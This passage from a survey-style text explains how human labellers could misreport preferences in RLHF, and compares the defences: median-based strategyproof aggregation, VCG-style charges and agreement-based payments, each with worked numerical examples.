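These results take each person's reported preferences as given, but a developer has to estimate them from noisy comparisons. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies lying in those comparisons and shows that labellers can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and the cautious method of Zhong and colleagues.

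Suppose one labeller cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer a has half a unit of each, while answer b has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both labellers are honest, a wins with a total of 1 to b's 0.75. If the first pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins. Her true return rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeller's falls from 0.5 to zero. In the worst case, a single labeller who lies about a feature that nobody cares about can eliminate almost all achievable welfare.

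Strategyproof methods can still produce poor outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average welfare, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about which voting rules are strategyproof. Suppose each of 100 labellers has a different favourite answer that is worthless to the others, and all of them like a compromise almost as much as their favourite. A random dictatorship, which picks a labeller at random and chooses their favourite, never chooses the compromise, so it gets only about 1% of the possible welfare.

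They get around this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust the average level of each feature independently. Their algorithm then has three steps:

1. It fits a separate reward model to each labeller's comparisons and works out a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the labellers' weights. The margins of error give a range of possible medians.
3. It picks the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable medians in that range.

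Suppose five labellers give warmth weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. If the last one reports 300, the average jumps from 0.6 to 60, but the median stays at 1. With perfect estimates, the chosen policy is as warm as possible if the median is positive and as cold as possible if it is negative, so using the median amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The vote is safe from manipulation only if the features are independent. If more warmth meant less detail, a labeller could gain by lying about warmth, as happened with answers a and b.

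With real data, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the median. Quadrupling the number of comparisons a labeller makes halves the proven upper bound on what she can gain by lying. The bound also depends on how well her comparisons cover everything the model might do, because a lie could move the model far from the best policy.

The method also has a welfare cost. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the coverage of the data, average welfare falls short of the best by at most

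√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. The second term means that doubling the number of labellers requires four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the same guarantee. The first term assumes that the median approaches the average as labellers are added, which is reasonable only if preferences are roughly symmetric. In an earlier example, 60% of people gained 0.1 from an answer and 40% lost 1. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, however many people take part.

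### Charging people for their influence

Money can also discourage lying. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows why labellers might lie when they report a probability for each answer. In its example, one labeller gives the first of two answers 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. The planner takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the first answer gets one-third. If the first labeller instead reports about 87%, it gets the 60% she wanted.

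Their solution adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. In the running example, suppose a unit of money is worth a unit of return. If group 2 doubles its reported returns to get B, it gains 3 but pays the 4 that group 1 loses, so it does better by reporting honestly. But a group may have to pay even if it reports honestly. Without group 1, the planner would choose C, which gives group 2 a return of 4.2 instead of the 1 it gets from A, so group 1 pays 3.2.

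Park and colleagues prove that, under their charges, labellers always do best by reporting honestly, and that the result maximises total welfare. In their proof, they measure each labeller's dissatisfaction with a particular formula for the distance between her opinion and the result, and subtract the charge from her welfare. This makes money the common scale for comparing people, so a poor group that cares a lot may be unable to pay for much influence. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as a tax, or that AI companies could use negative payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

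Other schemes pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such payments can encourage honesty when there is no correct answer to check against. But people could all agree to report the same fixed ranking. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes shuffling and rephrasing the answers that each annotator ranks, so that annotators can't coordinate by, for example, always putting the first answer on top. These payments probably work better against laziness than against lobbying, because somebody who wants to change a chatbot's politics may not mind losing a small fee.

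The methods make different assumptions about what participants know and whether the developer can identify them:

| Method | What participants need to know | What the developer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting by query and random dictatorship | Which answer they prefer, but not the weights or other people's votes | A way to stop people voting twice |
| Median of fitted models | Their own preferences, but not other people's | A record of who made each comparison, with one account per person |
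| Charges | Their own preferences and how the charge works | Each person's identity and a way to collect money |
| Payments based on agreement | That others are likely to answer honestly | A way to pay each person and keep answers separate |

A public chatbot often can't meet the requirements in the last column. *Users as Annotators* (2025) says that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are infeasible with ordinary anonymous users. Its method instead shows users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and treats a preference for the stronger model's answer as a sign of careful feedback. This may catch careless users, but it could also penalise people who honestly prefer the weaker model's style.

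### Whether people have manipulated feedback

None of these papers documents a case in which people misreported their preferences to steer a real model. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe labellers who might promote narratives they favour, and Park and colleagues compare them to users who give extreme ratings online. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) claims only that workers "may" misreport to gain influence or money, and cites research to support this.

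Small-scale manipulation would be hard to detect. In the kidney data that *Algorithmic Impact* uses, people changed their answers to 6.9% of repeated questions, so an inconsistent answer is poor evidence of lying. Someone who lied consistently would be hard to distinguish from someone with strong preferences.

The temptation to misreport also depends on how much influence one person has. With equal weights, each of the 2,387 chatbot annotators would have about 0.04% of the influence, so misreporting would hardly be worth the effort unless many of them coordinated. Each of the 19 participants in the food-rescue data would have about 5%, and recipient organisations had an obvious interest in where the food went.
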